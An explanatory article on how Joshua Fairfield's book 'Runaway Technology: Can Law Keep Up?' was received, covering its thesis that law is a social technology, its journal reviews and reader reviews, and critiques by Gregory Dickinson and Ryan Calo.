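# How Joshua Fairfield's Runaway Technology: Can Law Keep Up? was received

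## What does Runaway Technology argue?

*Runaway Technology: Can Law Keep Up?* is a book by Joshua Fairfield, a law professor at Washington and Lee University. Cambridge University Press published it in early 2021. It addresses the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than legislatures, regulators and courts can respond. Fairfield considers this claim widely accepted but false. He argues that law can keep up because it is also a technology, one that people make out of language and can improve as deliberately as they improve machines. Reviewers have disagreed about how useful this idea is in practice.

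Fairfield's mother was a lawyer, and his father was a computer scientist who helped found the language-teaching software company Rosetta Stone, according to Washington and Lee University's *Faculty Spotlight*. Fairfield worked for the company through college and then spent two years as its director of research and development before studying law at the University of Chicago. He has taught at Washington and Lee since 2007. An earlier book, *Owned* (2017), is about how little control buyers have over the digital goods and connected devices they pay for.

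### Law as a kind of language

The argument of *Runaway Technology* begins with cooperation. Ants and bees cooperate in huge numbers, but they can reorganize a colony only as fast as the species evolves. Fairfield calls language a human "superpower" because it lets people change how they live together without waiting for a genetic change, and he repeatedly compares this to a software upgrade. On Tech Refactored, a podcast from the Nebraska Governance and Technology Center, he gave a simple example: people, unlike ants, can get rid of a king and declare a republic.

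Fairfield describes law as the part of language in which people state how they have decided to live together. It consists of what he calls cooperative fictions, things that exist because people agree to act as if they do. Examples include money, companies, contracts and kingdoms. (He cites Yuval Noah Harari's popular history *Sapiens* here.) A lighter example is "next Tuesday". Nothing in nature marks the day, yet people who share the phrase can all turn up to the same meeting. He also counts the State of California and the principle that all people are created equal as cooperative fictions. He thinks the essential job of law is to invent good fictions, and he does not mean the word as a criticism.

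These fictions start small, when people who deal with one another work out norms about their relationships and resources. The norms spread and collide with other people's norms, and the ones that spread far enough become law. In *Law and the Language of the Future*, an essay for the publisher's blog that February, Fairfield (2021) placed the official part of lawmaking near the end of this process, when judges and legislators write opinions and statutes that record norms communities have already begun to use. He cites #MeToo, in which people found words for a wrong they had suffered, as an example of an early stage of lawmaking.

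Fairfield grants in the same essay that if law were only a set of codes in books, written after the fact, it could not keep up. But he replies that the codes are snapshots. In the book, he compares a lawyer who looks only at the present rules to a driver who watches the speedometer when he should be watching how fast the car is accelerating.

### Social technology and hard technology

Fairfield's step from "law is language" to "law is technology" depends on a broad definition of technology. On Tech Refactored, he borrowed one from the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem: "the domain of problems and their solutions". Law fits this definition because it deals with the problem of how to live together without violence. Fairfield calls the rules, norms and institutions that people invent for such problems "social technology", and physical and digital tools "hard technology".

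People often move a task between social arrangements and technical tools. In a classroom, everybody faces one speaker so that one person can inform many, and a podcast does the same job with recording equipment and the internet. Social arrangements and technical tools also depend on each other. Fairfield's example is the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic. He said that some American apps protected privacy well but failed because people distrusted them and did not use them, while New Zealand's apps worked despite poor privacy because people there trusted the government with the data.

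Fairfield counts law as a technology, so he considers it nonsense to say that law always lags behind technology. That would mean technology lags behind technology. Which kind of technology is ahead at a given moment depends on where people have put their effort.

Fairfield also thinks that law is ahead more often than people notice. He gave several examples in an interview with the legal software company Filevine when the book was new. A practicing lawyer could say within minutes that a court would let someone inherit Bitcoin, because old property law covers it. Any first-year law student asked who owns an asteroid mined by a robot would turn to the rule of first possession, under which an unowned thing belongs to whoever first takes hold of it. Hacking a stranger's pacemaker to switch it off is murder, just as killing them with a club would be. According to the book, regulators who hold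 off for years often do so on purpose, because they believe that rules written before a technology matures will be bad.

These quick answers come from analogy. This is easiest to see in the common law, which judges build up case by case. A judge with a new problem looks for the earlier case it most resembles. European civil-law systems rely more on codes, and Fairfield said that scholars there do much of this work by connecting cases in treatises that courts then follow.

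Fairfield discussed one analogy that has failed. American judges have compared electronic tracking of a car to a constable hiding underneath a carriage. But a constable has some reason to watch that person and forgets most of what he sees, whereas a tracking system can watch everyone and record everything. Fairfield does not take the bad analogy as proof that law has failed to keep up. He said that species go extinct, and nobody concludes from this that evolution doesn't happen. He thinks lawyers need a better comparison and suggested the panopticon, an imagined prison in which inmates are always open to view.

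### Why the opposite story persists

In the book's first chapter, Fairfield calls the widespread belief that law can't keep up with technology "propaganda advanced by technology companies" that want to escape responsibility for the harm their business models do. He also calls the failure to regulate a problem particular to the United States, since many other countries regulate new technologies when they decide to. The blog essay gives examples. Australia and New Zealand moved promptly against violent material on social media. Germany restricted Nazi propaganda on Facebook after the company had insisted that this was impossible. The European Union passed a law on personal data, then tested and reworked it, and American states began copying it.

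On Tech Refactored, Fairfield described one of the lobbying methods. When regulators and companies were discussing "Do Not Track", a proposed way for people to refuse online tracking, the companies supported the idea in public and then objected that no one could say what the phrase meant. Fairfield thinks lawyers fall for this because they define words for a living. By the same standard, nobody could have laws about liberty or democracy, which are just as hard to define.

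Fairfield also thinks the companies' story survives for lack of a better one, and he blames scientists, engineers and lawyers for that lack. He argues that scientists and engineers describe their work as neutral, when every choice of what to study or build points in some direction, at present most often toward corporate profit. Lawyers, in his view, should supply the missing purpose, which the essay calls a "guiding why". But he complains that legal scholars have turned their field into a minor branch of economics and survey research. He says they think that "their job is to be second-rate economists or laboratory scientists", and so they no longer invent the fictions that would help people cooperate. Fairfield himself has a background in law-and-economics and behavioral economics, and he says he has nothing against mathematical or empirical tools as such.

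### The conditions

Fairfield argues that law can keep up with technology, but only under demanding conditions. The first is to start immediately, because "unless we begin now", society will lose touch with its tools, and democracy with technology. He also claims that no state will survive as a liberal democracy if it fails to adapt the rule of law to new technology. He thinks law is already failing in some areas, and his main example is government surveillance. States watch their citizens because they can, he argues, and law does little to restrain them even where citizens broadly agree that it should.

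Fairfield also says that law needs new language, and that this language has to come from a community that uses it in a particular setting. He thinks an expert can't hand the public a finished vocabulary, so he presents the book as half of a conversation in which everything he says is provisional.

On Tech Refactored, Fairfield added that the people in the conversation must still be able to understand one another. He said that Americans now live in separate spheres of information and use the same words to mean different things, and that social media companies have made this worse by amplifying outrage. "Law can keep up, but not if we can't talk," he said. He also said that the United States does not currently have a healthy system.

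### The three parts, and what the last one proposes

Fairfield divides the book's ten chapters into three parts. The first, "Keeping Up: Law as Social Technology", covers the pacing problem and the speed at which law and technology change. The second, "Running on Words: Law as Cooperative Fiction", covers language, what has gone wrong with science, and legal fictions. It is the longest part, with more than 120 of the book's 283 pages of text. The third, "Law and the Language We Need", fills about a quarter of the book. Its chapters are "Why We Fail", "Jurisgenesis" and the six-page "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", which people put above a summary).

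"Jurisgenesis" means the creation of legal meaning. The American legal scholar Robert Cover popularized the word in a 1983 article, "Nomos and Narrative", which argued that communities of all kinds create legal meaning and that courts mostly limit it. When two communities read the law differently, a judge picks one reading and suppresses the other.

Fairfield described the same process on Tech Refactored, where the host, Gus Hurwitz, gave him a test case: a legislature passes a statute that says only "do not track". Consumers and companies disagree about what it means, and companies point out that any website has to keep some record of its visitors, for billing or to fix faults. Fairfield would let the dispute go to court. One side might tell of a child who was stalked and defrauded with tracking data, the other of a business that can't run without its logs. The judge lets one of the stories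 stand as precedent, without inventing anything, and later courts test that precedent against others. If it starts to do harm as circumstances change, people bring new stories and judges revisit it. Hurwitz asked whether this might take a generation or two. Fairfield answered that a working system moves quickly, and pointed to cryptocurrency, whose early users thought the law could not reach them until many of them went to jail.

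The remedy Fairfield has in mind is a way of making rules. He does not propose a particular statute or a new agency in the essay or in either interview, and the publisher's abstract for *Why We Fail* (2021) summarizes the whole book without listing measures separately. Cain Elliott, who had read the book before interviewing him for Filevine, said the closing chapters were about how the language of law can evolve.

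Fairfield told Filevine that a good law survives one new technology after another, much as a good scientific theory survives one experiment after another. His example was Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, act against unfair and deceptive business practices. He said nobody twenty years earlier had expected it to become the main basis for regulating privacy in the United States. Its wording was flexible enough to cover privacy, because a company that promises to use people's data in one way and then uses it in another has deceived them. He also wanted people who think differently back in the same discussion, on the practical ground that a group that excludes some of its members loses any solutions they would have offered.

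According to a reader on Goodreads, Fairfield ends by discussing the weaknesses of a political system that has slid from "one man, one vote" to "one dollar, one vote", and the book's last words are "Let's talk".

Fairfield was more specific on Tech Refactored about who should do the talking. He listed three features of communities whose language leaves people better off: nobody rules by force, the members bring very different skills and experience, and they share a goal. His examples included juries and research teams. The list was a set of tentative ideas for his next book, which he was still writing, and he asked listeners to email him better ones.

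## What did reviewers and early readers say?

Three periodicals reviewed *Runaway Technology*: *Metascience*, the *Canadian Law Library Review* and *Choice*. None is a law review, and two serve librarians who decide which books to buy. Cambridge University Press quotes a few words from each review on its page for Fairfield's book. The quotations are all favourable, as one would expect, since the publisher chose them to sell the book. They are good evidence that the reviewers liked something about it, but the full reviews may well contain criticism that Cambridge had no reason to reprint.

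Searches for the title turned up no fourth journal review and no symposium, in which several scholars respond to one book in the same journal, though they could have missed a symposium under another title. Some items that look like reviews are publicity. An advertisement in the back pages of Law & Social Inquiry (2021), a journal of the American Bar Foundation, includes warm praise for the book from Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor. Cambridge publishes both the journal and the book. The Living Library, a website about governance, has an entry for the book that repeats the publisher's description.

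### The journal reviews

Christina Spiesel, who reviewed the book for *Metascience*, called it "stimulating, intelligent, challenging" and encouraged people to read it. Cambridge's extract from her review leaves out text before and after those adjectives and again at the end, and the missing words could be compliments or complaints. *Metascience* reviews books on the history and philosophy of science and on science and technology studies, which examines how science and technology work within society. Its readers would have been particularly interested in the book's fifth chapter, "What Went Wrong with Science?" The extract doesn't cover that chapter, the idea of law as language, or whether Spiesel thought law could keep up.

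Sally Sax reviewed the book for the *Canadian Law Library Review*, the journal of the Canadian Association of Law Libraries. The journal's readers are mostly law library professionals, according to the University of Illinois Library's *Publication analysis* (2022). Sax wrote that the book would appeal to readers who want "a deeper understanding" of how people can use language, including the language of law, to change society and the law together. Of the three extracts, only hers mentions language.

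Sax is recommending the book to a certain kind of reader, as reviews in that journal usually do. In a 2021 issue of the Canadian Law Library Review, Erica Friesen, a librarian at Queen's University, similarly recommended a different book for "a deeper understanding of the link between language and the legal practice". In her sentence, Sax identifies who might enjoy Fairfield's account of law as language, but doesn't indicate whether she found it convincing.

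Reviewers for the journal also tend to include reservations. In the same issue, Krisandra Ivings, a librarian at the Supreme Court of Canada, praised a collection on access to justice but regretted that it had no summarizing conclusion or final call to action. Katarina Daniels of McGill University called a book on artificial intelligence and Canadian law a "must-purchase" for law libraries, but noted that it had no separate chapters on criminal law, employment or evidence. If Sax had similar reservations, a publisher would have left them out.

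Early in her review, Daniels told readers of the Canadian Law Library Review that law's slowness to adjust to new technology is "a well-known fact", although Fairfield wrote his book to overturn that belief.

J. A. Stever reviewed the book for *Choice*, a magazine from the Association of College and Research Libraries that helps academic librarians build their collections. Stever found Fairfield's arguments "not only entertaining but well written" and gave the book the grade "Highly recommended", which means Stever thought academic libraries should have it. The rest of the extract is about how well Fairfield writes and doesn't show whether Stever agreed with the arguments.

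### Endorsements from colleagues

Cambridge also prints promotional endorsements from three professors, Edward Castronova, Woodrow Hartzog and Aaron Perzanowski. In his acknowledgements, Fairfield says he is "deeply indebted to the intellectual input" of 24 people, including all three endorsers. Their praise is therefore weak evidence of how an independent reader would judge the book. It is more useful for showing what colleagues who had discussed the work with Fairfield thought it was about.

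Castronova, who studies the economics of virtual worlds at Indiana University, read the book as being about democracy. In a comment of only a sentence or two, he asked whether democracy can keep pace with technology and answered yes, "but only if we swiftly adapt the language of law itself", which is Fairfield's condition.

Perzanowski, then at Case Western Reserve University, focused more on power, which he wrote has moved in recent decades from legal institutions to private actors and the technologies they control. He credited Fairfield with rejecting current policymaking's habits of reducing everything to economics and of assuming that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt to it (technological determinism). Perzanowski described law as a set of tools for building, questioning and justifying the stories that guide a culture, which is the fullest statement of Fairfield's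 idea of law in any of the endorsements or journal extracts.

Hartzog, a privacy scholar at Northeastern University, mostly praised how the book is written, calling it urgent, erudite, accessible and funny in places. He also said people should read it both for its answer to the question in the subtitle and because it shows law as "a tool for human flourishing". The Columns, the news magazine of Fairfield's university, reprinted endorsements under the heading "Praise for the Book".

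Many of the people best qualified to review the book had already helped with it. Fairfield says it came out of several years of conferences and conversations, and he thanks many of the best-known American scholars of law and technology, among them Ryan Calo, Margot Kaminsky, Andrew Selbst, Ari Waldman, Eric Goldman and Brett Frischmann. He also thanks Gus Hurwitz, who interviewed him on Tech Refactored.

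### The Cambridge event

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, announced an event about the book for 18 February 2021, a week before publication. MCTD's notice, *Can Democracy Keep Pace with Digital Technology?* (2021), lists two other scholars alongside Fairfield. Julia Powles directed the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab at the University of Western Australia and worked on power in the digital economy. Simon Deakin, a Cambridge law professor, was leading research on law, digitalisation and artificial intelligence, and had recently co-edited *Is Law Computable?*, a collection of critical essays on law and AI.

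Either of them could have given the book a serious test. But the notice contains only their biographies, with no recording or account of what they said, so it doesn't show whether they agreed with Fairfield.

The notice calls the book "striking", though much of its description seems to come from the publisher's material. Perzanowski had written that Fairfield "reminds us" that law is a "dynamic social technology" with tools for adapting and interrogating a culture's narratives. MCTD used the same phrases in nearly the same order. The event's title also closely resembles Castronova's question about democracy. The notice shows that a Cambridge research centre thought the book worth an event, but it probably shouldn't count as a separate opinion of the book's argument.

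### Readers of advance copies

Most of the reviews that anyone can read in full are by members of the public. NetGalley is a website where publishers give readers advance copies in exchange for honest reviews. Its page for Fairfield's book has four reviews, three of them favourable. The two longest, one for the book and one largely against it, also appear on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, under the names Gary and J, but are counted only once here.

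Gary was "most happily surprised" to find that the book defends law. The title had led him to expect an unfair fight between fast-moving technology and legislators who can't follow it, and he recalled the 2018 Senate hearing at which Mark Zuckerberg had to explain the internet to elderly senators. He admired Fairfield's case that interpretive fields such as law and anthropology can hold their own against the hard sciences, and by the end he was "convinced that Law is alive and kicking" and fully able to keep up.

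Gary is the clearest case of a reader whose mind the book changed, but he doesn't say which argument did it, and he says he likes nonfiction that persuades him to adopt a new opinion. His conclusion is stronger than Fairfield's, which comes with demanding conditions.

J. posted a much less friendly review in December 2020, nearly three months before publication. J. found "brilliant nuggets of information" in the book but thought that most of them had nothing to do with law or technology. J. also found the book far too long and so disorganized that the section headings hardly helped. J. complained of "too many vague plans of how to move forward" and wanted a concrete thesis instead of hypotheticals and summaries of other people's books. J. compared the book to a law school textbook and pointed to its price as evidence, though NetGalley lists the paperback at $19.95. Despite these criticisms,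 J. was unsure whether to recommend it.

Gary and J. both noticed how many disciplines the book draws on, but disagreed about whether that was a virtue. Gary was delighted to get anthropology, philosophy, political science and economics "all in just one book". J. gave a similar list, including sociology and scientific theory, as the reason the argument got lost. The subtitle may have misled some readers, since it suggests a book about law and technology, while the longest part is about language, science and legal fictions. Fairfield does hint at the focus on language early, opening the first chapter with "We need to talk."

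J.'s sharpest example is the word "eusocial", which biologists use for species such as ants and bees that live in highly cooperative colonies. J. said that it comes up "umpteen times in a single chapter" and asked why a book on law was discussing zoology. Fairfield uses the insects as a contrast with human language. J. had mostly understood this and was objecting to the repetition, writing "You made your point about 17 analogies ago". Defending the argument doesn't answer that complaint, which is about editing.

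J. also offered a two-sentence summary so that others wouldn't have to read the book. It begins well, describing law as a language that people use to fit new technology into society, but then says that lawmakers must revise old laws to anticipate the next advance and its problems before the public gets it. That is hard to reconcile with Fairfield's praise, in the Filevine interview, for laws flexible enough to cover technologies that nobody foresaw. J. may have read carelessly, or the book may leave some readers unsure what Fairfield wants lawmakers to do, in which case the mistake supports J.'s charge of vagueness.

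The two remaining NetGalley reviews are a few sentences each. One reader learned how regulation could rein in current technology and liked getting the history of law in lay language. The other enjoyed the idea of social technology but didn't agree with everything in the book. Unlike Gary and J., this reader found it "an easy read". Neither reviewer says which arguments were persuasive or unpersuasive.

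On Goodreads, 15 people have rated Fairfield's book, for an average of 3.4 stars. Two gave it five stars, eight gave it three, four gave it four and one gave it one. So few ratings are weak evidence of what readers thought. If the one-star reader had given five stars, the average would have been almost 3.7.

That reader left a review in March 2021 and was more critical than J., who thought Fairfield had buried a decent idea. This reader thought Fairfield didn't know enough about his subjects. They say the book starts well but soon stops being about law or technology. By page 76, they claim, Fairfield is complaining that legislators can't make law for technology because only academics and jurists are real lawyers. They dismiss his view of science as "a little knowledge", without giving an example. They also object that he treats killer robots and machines with their own goals as the only threats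 from AI. They think the greatest threat is that governments and businesses will use AI for purposes that harm most people.

Some of this criticism is hard to reconcile with Fairfield's other statements. In his essay for the publisher's blog, he gave legislators and judges the same role in making law. He also criticizes both state surveillance and technology companies, so he can hardly have overlooked the danger from governments and businesses in general. The objection could still be fair if limited to what he wrote about AI. Gary mentions that the book discusses the pitfalls of relying too much on AI, which suggests that its treatment of the subject is at least broader than the one-star review implies, but he gives no details.

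The same reader explained that the review was on Goodreads because the book had arrived as a candidate for a column in which the reader doesn't publish negative reviews.

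## Is the book too optimistic, or too vague to act on?

*Runaway Technology* has drawn few sustained objections in print. Gus Hurwitz, a friendly interviewer, asked the sharpest questions. A law professor who doesn't mention the book makes the fullest case for a rival view.

### Law can move quickly, but will it?

On Tech Refactored, Hurwitz asked whether courts might need a generation or two. He also wondered whether Americans now rely so heavily on statutes that the common law no longer serves its old function. Either way, the law's ability to change quickly is little comfort if legislatures and courts don't change it.

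Fairfield didn't return to the question about statutes. As evidence that law can move quickly, he relied on the early cryptocurrency prosecutions. He said he had never seen law develop so fast, and that it did so because cryptocurrency touched the banking system.

Fairfield's cryptocurrency example doesn't fully support his argument. He said "Law was already there," which suggests that prosecutors were mostly applying existing rules to people who thought they had escaped them. Writing new rules for a new kind of money is a bigger job. In the book's opening pages, while setting out the view he goes on to reject, Fairfield writes that money has changed from dollars to checks to credit cards to Bitcoin "all faster than regulators can react".

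A harder case for him is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose history Gregory Dickinson recounts in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation. Congress passed the act in 1986 to punish people who broke into government and financial computers. Ten years later, it extended the act to almost any machine connected to the internet. The act forbids a person to "exceed authorized access", but the meaning of that phrase was unclear. On one reading, an employee who checked her personal email at work against company policy was committing a federal offence. Appeals courts disagreed about this for decades. The Supreme Court first took up the question in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a license-plate database for private reasons. It ruled six to three that the act covers people who obtain information they have no right to see, but not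 those who misuse information they are allowed to see.

That took 35 years, about the generation Hurwitz had in mind. Neither Hurwitz nor Dickinson uses the case to criticize Fairfield, but it was a fight over a short, broad phrase in a statute, and Fairfield would leave that kind of dispute to judges.

Fairfield says in the first chapter that he wants to be "identifiably wrong where I am wrong". For that, he needs a way to tell whether a legal system is healthy without looking at how fast it moves. Otherwise, he could blame any long delay, including those in the American system, on bad health rather than on the limits of law, and no delay could count against his thesis.

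Fairfield does have a candidate: whether people share a common language. On Tech Refactored, he cited work by Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, that traces who connects with whom on Twitter. As Fairfield describes it, the work shows the center-right vanishing and a separate sphere of information forming beyond it. Researchers can measure a split like that without knowing how fast law moves. But his best example fits badly, because by his own account American law moved at record speed against cryptocurrency users when Americans had stopped understanding one another.

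Prosecutors, judges and bankers may share enough professional language to manage without the public. In that case, Fairfield's condition would matter most for questions that voters must decide, such as how much privacy to protect or what social media companies should be held responsible for. Limiting the condition in this way would make his thesis narrower but easier to defend, though no reviewer has raised the point.

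Hurwitz also asked whether the internet had made Americans' disagreements worse or only revealed them. People whom majority politics used to ignore can now find one another and organize, which creates tension over questions that previously went unnoticed. Fairfield agreed in part, saying that gay and transgender teenagers had needed online communities for their safety, but that platforms had also amplified extremists. Hurwitz's question matters for Fairfield's thesis, since an older common language may have seemed common partly because some people had no say in it. Fairfield wants to recover a shared language and then improve on it. He thinks online communities could eventually do better than conversations at kitchen tables, but are nowhere near doing so.

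Fairfield's argument also has a circular problem that neither man mentioned. He holds social media companies largely responsible for the loss of common language and wants law to restrain them, but he also says that law can't keep up without common language. Something else would have to improve first, and he seems to put his hopes in small groups of people who talk face to face or work toward a shared goal.

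With its conditions in place, Fairfield's thesis is that nothing in the nature of law makes it too slow for technology. His best evidence is that other countries have regulated technology companies when they chose to. If law were slow by nature, it would be slow everywhere. That is a good answer to anyone who says that law *can't* keep up, and it removes an excuse for not trying. But it gives no reason to expect that American law *will* keep up, and Fairfield doesn't promise that it will. He warns in the first chapter that we are "dangerously close to a post-legal era", in which governments may do whatever they are able to do. The charge of optimism fits his short answer to the question in his subtitle better than it fits his view of the United States.

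### What someone could do with the proposals

The NetGalley reviewer J. has a point in complaining of "too many vague plans". *Can Law Keep Up?* (2021), Washington and Lee University's announcement of the book, quotes Fairfield as saying that "we need a new kind of law", one that reflects how people use language to cooperate, but this is too vague to draft a bill from.

In Filevine's *Chasing Runaway Technology with Joshua A. T. Fairfield*, Fairfield gave a reason for not being more specific. He borrowed an example from Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, about how many hours a week a 12-year-old should work in a factory. No number is right, and the way forward is to stop asking and think differently about childhood. A critic who demands precise answers about technology may also be asking the wrong question.

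Child labor is a good example, but its history doesn't fully support the argument. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 limited children under 13 in most textile mills to 48 hours a week, and it paid inspectors to check. Later laws lowered the hours and raised the ages. People's idea of childhood changed over the same period, partly because of these specific, inadequate rules. Waiting for better language before proposing a limit would have left children at work in the meantime.

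Fairfield also distrusts definitions. When asked on Tech Refactored what privacy is, he described it as the set of situations in which people make reasonable claims to it. He admitted that this is circular but said that all language is, and pointed out that the word "run" has 645 uses. He would look at situations in which people ask for privacy and see whether they do better or worse when society grants it.

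This is a sensible way to think about privacy, but a company that wants to know whether it may keep its visitor logs would learn very little from it. Dickinson explains the trade-off between rules and standards using work by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. A rule, such as a speed limit, is harder to write because lawmakers have to settle its content beforehand. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", is easier to write but harder to apply, because drivers have to guess what it requires and courts have to decide afterwards. Montana tried a reasonable-speed standard from 1995 to 1998, and Dickinson thinks most drivers prefer a posted limit. Standards do cope better when technology is changing quickly, which is Fairfield's main concern, but judges still have to work out the specifics.

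In one place, Fairfield comes close to an immediately usable proposal. He told both interviewers that what companies call privacy policies are really "data use policies", since they mostly explain what a company will do with people's data. He offered this as a correction to the way people talk, but a regulator could turn it into a rule about what companies may call such documents, which would be easy to understand and cheap to obey. A chapter of such suggestions would have answered much of J.'s complaint.

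### Should law try to keep up?

According to the university's announcement, Fairfield claims that existing law already covers most new technology and that society needs a new kind of law. Dickinson, who teaches at the University of Nebraska, accepts something like the first claim but rejects the second. In his view, "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". His article competes with the book but doesn't reply to it, since he cites Hurwitz and several of the scholars Fairfield thanks in his acknowledgements but never Fairfield himself.

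Dickinson begins with a historical pattern in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it. When passenger elevators arrived in the nineteenth century, judges handled accidents by asking, as usual, whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Legislatures added special rules anyway. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

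He then argues that general law can deal with AI in the same way. ChatGPT, for example, falsely said that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Existing defamation law can cover such a case, because liability depends on whether someone published a false and damaging statement and was at fault in doing so, regardless of who composed the words. A company can be at fault in how it designs a chatbot or in leaving a known error uncorrected.

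Much of this could have come from Fairfield, who makes the same kind of argument about Bitcoin and pacemakers. Both men admire the common law and praise the broad wording of the Federal Trade Commission Act, but they disagree about what legislatures should do. Dickinson thinks lawmakers can't know enough about a new technology to write good rules for it, since most of the relevant knowledge is scattered among the people who use it. Lawmakers therefore turn to the companies, which help to write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. He concludes that "innovation proceeds unless and until it demonstrably causes harm".

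Both men also distrust large technology companies. Fairfield thinks they spread the idea that law can't keep up to escape regulation, while Dickinson thinks they welcome regulation to control it. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy act, the sort of state law that Fairfield praises for not waiting on Congress. Legislators rushed it through to head off a stricter ballot measure and relied partly on wording from lobbyists. Dickinson grants that it still gave people meaningful new rights. The companies may well do both, first resisting a law and then shaping it if they can't stop it.

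The charge that Fairfield wants law to hurry is partly fair. He accepts that regulators often wait for years on purpose, which is close to Dickinson's advice. But he also writes of how to "accelerate law", and he says in his blog essay that our language can "sprint ahead" of experience. He wants law to anticipate technology and guide it, whereas Dickinson wants it to respond to injuries.

Fairfield's best answer to Dickinson would be that nobody sues over some harms. If a company tracks millions of people and harms each slightly, few will notice, and fewer will hire a lawyer. Dickinson makes the same point about lobbying, where a company with a lot at stake beats a public whose members each have little at stake. He doesn't apply it to lawsuits, although it weakens his case for leaving matters to the courts.

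In his history of the elevator, he mentions special laws that also required safety clutches and automatic doors, but he gives no accident figures from before and after, so readers can't tell whether the laws saved lives. He also isn't much more specific than Fairfield about hard cases. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid something that isn't there and nobody can find the faulty part, he says courts might leave the injured person to bear the loss, make the company prove that it was careful, or hold it liable without fault, but he doesn't choose among them.

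Dickinson also takes the pacing problem more seriously than his confidence in old law would suggest. He calls the slowness of agency rulemaking "catastrophic" in fields such as AI. He thinks judges escape the problem, while Fairfield thinks everyone can. The record of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is awkward for both. Dickinson can blame Congress for writing a bad statute, but judges then took decades to agree on what it meant.

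### The contact-tracing apps

Fairfield attributes the success of New Zealand's COVID-19 contact-tracing apps to public trust, and the failure of those in Virginia and California to distrust. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, rejected that kind of explanation in an interview with Justin Hendrix (2025), *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*. He said the apps were "never ever going to work" because phones aren't made for that purpose. He compared people who blame low use or privacy worries to faith healers who tell the sick that they would have recovered had they believed more. Calo had argued early on, in an article with a security expert and an epidemiologist, that the apps couldn't do what their makers hoped. He mentioned Fairfield in the interview when discussing how to define technology, but wasn't answering him about the apps.

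New Zealand's experience should help decide between Calo and Fairfield. If many people there used an app and it prevented infections, Calo is wrong. Fairfield says the apps had "massive uptake", but he gives no figures for use or for infections prevented. He also says officials followed up in person at people's homes, which is ordinary contact tracing and could have worked with a poor app or with none.

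His argument about privacy is also weak. He called New Zealand's apps "terrible" on privacy and praised the American ones for using a framework that Apple and Google had designed to protect it. But New Zealand's official app, NZ COVID Tracer, kept people's records of where they had been on their own phones, and in December 2020 it added Bluetooth tracing built on the same framework. The two countries' apps were therefore more alike than he suggests.

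Calo's account fits what Fairfield describes at least as well as Fairfield's own does. It is also compatible with the idea of social technology, since officials who knock on doors are a social arrangement. Fairfield complains in the same interview that people keep trying to "hard-tech design" their way out of social problems, and a contact-tracing app that never could have worked would be an example. But it is risky to assume that distrust must explain why a technology failed, because the technology may just have been wrong for the job.

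### Nevada's first driverless-car law

Calo told Hendrix another story, for a different purpose, that tests Fairfield's and Dickinson's claims together. Around 2010, Google asked Nevada for a law that would let it run driverless cars in the state. Legislators wrote the law around Google's car, covering any car in which a computer did what a driver would ordinarily do. Makers of luxury cars then discovered that they might need special license plates and a $10 million bond because of their self-parking and cruise-control systems. Within a year of passing the law, Nevada had to repeal it and start over.

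The story illustrates Dickinson's argument well, because lawmakers acted early, knew too little, and relied on the company that wanted the law to explain the technology. But it also supports Fairfield's view. A legislature got ahead of a technology, made a mistake, heard from the people it had overlooked, and corrected itself faster than most courts would have decided an appeal. This is much the process he recommends, and it happened through a statute, which Dickinson regards as the slow and brittle way to make law.

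The repair was probably quick because the mistake hurt car companies, whose lawyers read new statutes. In Fairfield's cryptocurrency example, the law also moved fast once banking was at stake. The computer fraud act might have made an office worker a criminal for checking her email, but she had nobody comparable to call the legislature, and the Supreme Court didn't reach her question until 2021.

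## How have scholars of law, technology and AI used the book?

Other scholars have cited *Runaway Technology* only occasionally. In April 2026, five years after publication, Cambridge's page for the book listed 28 citing works, a small number for a book on such a widely discussed question. Where the reason for a citation is clear, it is usually the idea that law is a technology, or simply that Fairfield has written about law's speed.

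### What the count includes

The citation count comes from Crossref, a registry where publishers record their publications, often with each work's list of references. Each registered reference to Fairfield's book adds one to the total, whether the author discusses it for ten pages or mentions it once in a footnote.

Crossref's count misses many citations. A lot of student-edited American law reviews don't send Crossref their references, so the count probably leaves out some of the writing by Fairfield's closest colleagues. It may also leave out authors who cite a single chapter, because Cambridge registers chapters separately. It excludes podcasts and most blog posts. Google Scholar, which searches the texts of articles, would probably give a higher figure.

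An older list, Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations*, identified 18 citing works by name as of April 2024. The book gained ten more in the next two years, close to its earlier rate of five or six a year. The 18 works come from 13 authors or teams. One criminal-law scholar in Kraków wrote or co-wrote five of them, and two are chapters of the same book on the economy of the metaverse.

Their subjects vary widely. Kate Falconer wrote about cryopreservation and legal personhood, Tommaso Fia about trade secrets in data, and Julia Rone about protests against data centres in North Holland. Robots are the most common subject, and Paula Sweeney asked whether destroying a beloved robot could be a hate crime. Several titles concern the governance of AI or automated systems, including Lucas Haitsma's on algorithmic discrimination and Philipp Hacker and Jürgen Neyer's on smart cities. The titles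 don't show what each writer thought of Fairfield's argument or whether the book mattered to the work.

Vincent Goding and Kieran Tranter's 2021 paper on Australian embryo and cloning law has the title closest to Fairfield's thesis, with the words "law is technology". But Tranter had already used "Law as Technology" in the subtitle of a 2018 book, so the resemblance is weak evidence of Fairfield's influence.

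The list reaches beyond the people who helped with the book. It includes none of the three endorsers, nor Calo, Hurwitz and several other colleagues whom Fairfield thanks. Most of the authors work in Europe or Australia. This is a good sign that strangers have read the book, although the gap in Crossref's coverage exaggerates the pattern, since Crossref is most likely to miss citations by American colleagues in law reviews. At least one author had a possible connection to the book's launch, because Rone was a researcher at the Minderoo Centre in Cambridge, which held the event.

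### Calo's narrower definition

Ryan Calo, who wrote *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* (Oxford University Press, 2025), has responded most directly to Fairfield's central idea, though only in a few sentences. In the interview with Hendrix, he explained that "wonderful scholars like Josh Fairfield talk about law itself as a technology", and that the sociologist Ruha Benjamin talks about race as one. He wanted readers to know that he meant something narrower by "technology".

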